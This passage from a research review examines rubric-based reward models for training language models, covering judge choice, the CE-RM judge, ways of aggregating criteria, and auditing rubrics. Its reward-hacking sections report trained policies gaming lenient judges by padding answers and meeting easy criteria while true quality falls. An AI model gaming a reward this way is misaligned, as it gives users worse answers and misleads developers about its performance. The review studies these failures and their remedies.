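|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria from a model that had no reference answer | 32.0 |
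| Criteria from a model that had one | 35.9 |
| Criteria from people | 34.8 |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best list of criteria. The list adds the remaining 4.2, but HealthBench also grades responses against physician-written lists, so it may favour a policy trained on lists.

The importance labels didn't help. A policy trained without them scored 38.8%, and one trained with them scored 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues also suggest that lists help small judges most. A 7-billion-parameter judge produced a policy 4.7 points better with a list than without, but for a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was 0.1 points.

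### Two judges with the same list

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the lists of criteria and the single overall score but varied the judge. Training the same 4-billion-parameter policy with five different judges produced HealthBench scores from 29.6% to 33.9%, compared with 25.7% before training. The 4.3-point spread between judges was about as large as the 3.9-point gain from training with the weakest judge.

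They then combined two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each judge prints a digit from 1 to 5 with no critique, so its probabilities are still spread over several scores. Software calculates the mean and variance of those probabilities and gives each judge a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge has a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 0.2, and the other has a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1.0. Their confidences are 0.83 and 0.5, so the weighted average is 3.9, while the unweighted average is 3.8. If the two means differ by more than 1.2 points, the response gets the average reward of its group, so it has no effect on the update.

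Weighting by confidence alone gave 33.0%, slightly worse than either judge by itself. Leaving out the disputed responses as well raised the score to 36.4%. The result held when a model from another family graded the responses, but it depends heavily on the cut-off for leaving responses out. On half of the HealthBench prompts, a cut-off of 1.2 points gave 36.5%, while 1.0 gave 23.5%, well below the 33.1% from keeping every response. Such a small change should not matter so much, which suggests that luck in individual training runs affects these scores. On GPQA Diamond, the lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

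A single score can hide a failed criterion, as one of the disputed responses shows. An essential criterion required the response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the response 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. In later runs with these two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score to 99.6% of the disputed responses. With a separate check for each criterion, a developer could at least see which one the higher-scoring judge had marked as met.

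### CE-RM: one list for every response

DeepSeek-GRM can judge different responses by different criteria. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a 4-billion-parameter judge to write the criteria from the user's request alone. The judge then applies the same list to each response in turn, giving a sub-score for each criterion and an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The overall score is not a fixed sum of the sub-scores, and the judge may adjust it for something the list missed. Smaller steps of 0.1 often produced scores that the judge's own evidence did not support.

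CE-RM learns from about 5,700 pairs of responses. For each pair, it writes four lists of criteria and uses each list to score both responses twice. Each of the preferred response's two scores is then compared with each of the rejected response's two scores, which gives four comparisons per list. A list's reward is the share of these comparisons that the preferred response wins. Each evaluation receives a reward in a similar way, so CE-RM learns both to write useful criteria and to apply them.

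On five benchmarks, CE-RM averaged 77.4% with one score per response and 80.2% when four scores per response were averaged. The best 8-billion-parameter judge in the comparison averaged 73.8%. The evidence is less clear for CE-RM's strength in best-of-N selection, which Hu and colleagues emphasise. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, CE-RM scored 74.6%, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.9%. It moved slightly ahead, to 76.3%, only when four scores were averaged.

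The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using groups of eight responses. One of the other judges had similar training to CE-RM but wrote its criteria after reading each response. The policies' scores on Arena-Hard were:

| Judge during training | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
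| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion parameters | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Criteria written after the response | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of a shared list, and it helped on every measure.

Hu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why accuracy on benchmarks overstates how useful a judge is in training. Most generative reward models compare two responses, and most benchmarks test them that way, but a pairwise judge needs many comparisons to score a whole group for GRPO. A judge that writes new criteria for each response also has more chances to be inconsistent in a large group than in a pair. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, sharing one list of criteria across responses improved accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 point with four and 1.5 points with six. This pattern fits the explanation,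 though the three benchmarks also differ in other ways.

CE-RM's scores depend heavily on the list of criteria. When it judged the same response several times with one list, the variance of the scores was 0.18. With a new list each time, the variance was 0.44, so the choice of list caused nearly 60% of it. If all responses are judged with the same list and it is too strict, their scores drop together, which does little harm in GRPO.

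A judge's large lead on benchmarks can bring only a small gain in training. CE-RM's average on the five benchmarks was 21 points higher than CompassJudger's. With groups of four responses, the policies trained with these two judges were 0.7 points apart on the original Arena-Hard, well within the margin of error, but 15.8 points apart on creative writing.

### When the policy learns to please the judge

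All of these scores are open to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it occurred when criteria were checked separately and software added up the results. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same criteria.

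With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these by weight at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting a criterion that the response had only partly met, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

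Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that quality can fall during training as well as level off. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on lists of medical criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's responses to other prompts every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was too strict or too lenient by a constant amount could not produce such a decline, because its error would not change during training.

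Their remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, the same ones for every response to a prompt, so the policy can't always rely on the easy ones. Late in training, this raised Claude's score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the best policy trained with the remedy averaged 57.4% late in training, compared with the ordinary policy's peak of 67.5%. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, though finding it requires regular checks by a judge that costs about 20 times as much.

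#### What the list leaves out

A stronger judge can't make up for a list of criteria that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. Panel judges who saw the list preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the list, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They found the trained policy's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight in these lists, so adding material was usually the best way to raise the score.

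Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe this as rewarding recall without precision. Their reward, FORK, also measures the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combines the two:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Coverage is the usual weighted sum. A response with 90% coverage and 30% precision gets 0.45, while one with 70% of each gets 0.70. After training on medical prompts with various rewards, GPT-5.4 compared each policy's responses with the untrained model's, without seeing the list:

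| Reward | Coverage (%) | Wins against the untrained model (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | | 2,432 |
| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with accuracy and necessity added to the list | 37.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| One overall comparison with the untrained model | 27.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

One overall comparison did almost as well as FORK on wins, but had less coverage. It had an advantage on this test because it rewards the policy for beating the untrained model, which the test also measures. Even so, the accuracy and necessity criteria were far more effective when the judge considered them in one overall verdict than when it checked them as two extra items on a long list.

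### How adding up the criteria changes the result

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up the criteria can itself cause much of the harm. It attributes this to trades like the one in the bread example, where meeting several easy criteria makes up for bad advice. Each criterion earns a fixed reward however hard it is, so the easiest way for a policy to gain reward is to meet the easy ones. Tests on the model's answers before training already showed this incentive. A superficial addition raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

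The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on lists of medical criteria and varied how the criteria counted. Below, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed lists, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians about whether the response gets the main decision right for the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
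| Separate checks, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

An all-or-nothing group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. If good advice and correct reasons formed one group in the bread example, the clear response with useless advice would get 0.2 instead of 0.5. ProRubric, the paper's method, rewrites each group as a single description and names a fault that makes the whole group fail.

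In medicine, one overall score did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting, which agrees with the better results that Gunjal and colleagues got from implicit aggregation. But in science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while one overall score recovered at most 3.2. None of the methods brought medical appropriateness back to its level before training. Writing was the only one of the four subjects in which appropriateness rose even with separate checks.

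All these estimates of quality come from language models, which can disagree sharply. When two of them compared the science responses without a list of criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's response in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. The medical result is better supported because both favored the untrained model.

#### Equal weights with unequal influence

Adding up criterion scores can also rank responses wrongly when the judge gives each criterion a graded score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They define a criterion's reward gain as the average difference in score between responses that meet it and responses that don't. The judge's probabilities are more extreme for some criteria than for others, so the gains differ.

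Suppose a missed criterion always scores 0. Meeting the criterion for clear steps adds 4 points, being brief adds 4 and mentioning the freezer adds 10. A response that is clear and brief totals 8, while one that only mentions the freezer totals 10. The second response ranks higher although it meets fewer criteria and all three have the same weight. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two average scores into three parts:

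difference = effect of the number of criteria met + effect of unequal gains + noise

The average gain here is 6, so meeting one more criterion out of three gives the clear, brief response a lead of 2. Unequal gains reduce that lead by 2.67, which leaves the response 0.67 behind.

Making all the gains equal made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise. Counting yes-or-no verdicts gave only 31.4%, because it creates many ties. The researchers instead limited how high or low any single score can go, recalculating the limits for each group, and this raised the share to 77.2%. With a stronger judge, the improvement was smaller, from 84.9% to 85.4%.

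Limiting the scores helped more in training. Training with limited scores raised a policy's result on the WritingBench benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with the original scores raised it to 45.8. The ranking tests count the response that meets the most criteria as the best, so they measure how faithfully a total reflects the list, but not whether the list reflects quality.

### Auditing and repairing a list

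Yang, Guo and colleagues call lists of criteria explicit and auditable, since developers can read and correct them. For example, a science list published in *Rubrics as Rewards* requires the response to explain how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, repeating what is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question. The reference answer was a single sentence about boric acid, so most of the seven criteria must have come from the model that wrote the list. Anyone who compares the list with the question and reference answer can spot both problems.

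Mahmoud and colleagues also read the criteria to calculate how much of the reward was for adding content. Because the lists are readable, *RubricArmor* (2026) can repair faults in them before training. It can therefore be combined with remedies that act during training, such as leaving out random criteria.

A list of criteria can be edited, but editing it may not solve the problem. In the medical experiment by Ryu and colleagues, giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid raised the policy's win rate only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding new criteria throughout training, based on comparisons with the untrained model's responses, raised it to 10.6%. FORK kept the original list and reached 68.0% by changing how the reward treated the parts of the response that the list didn't cover.
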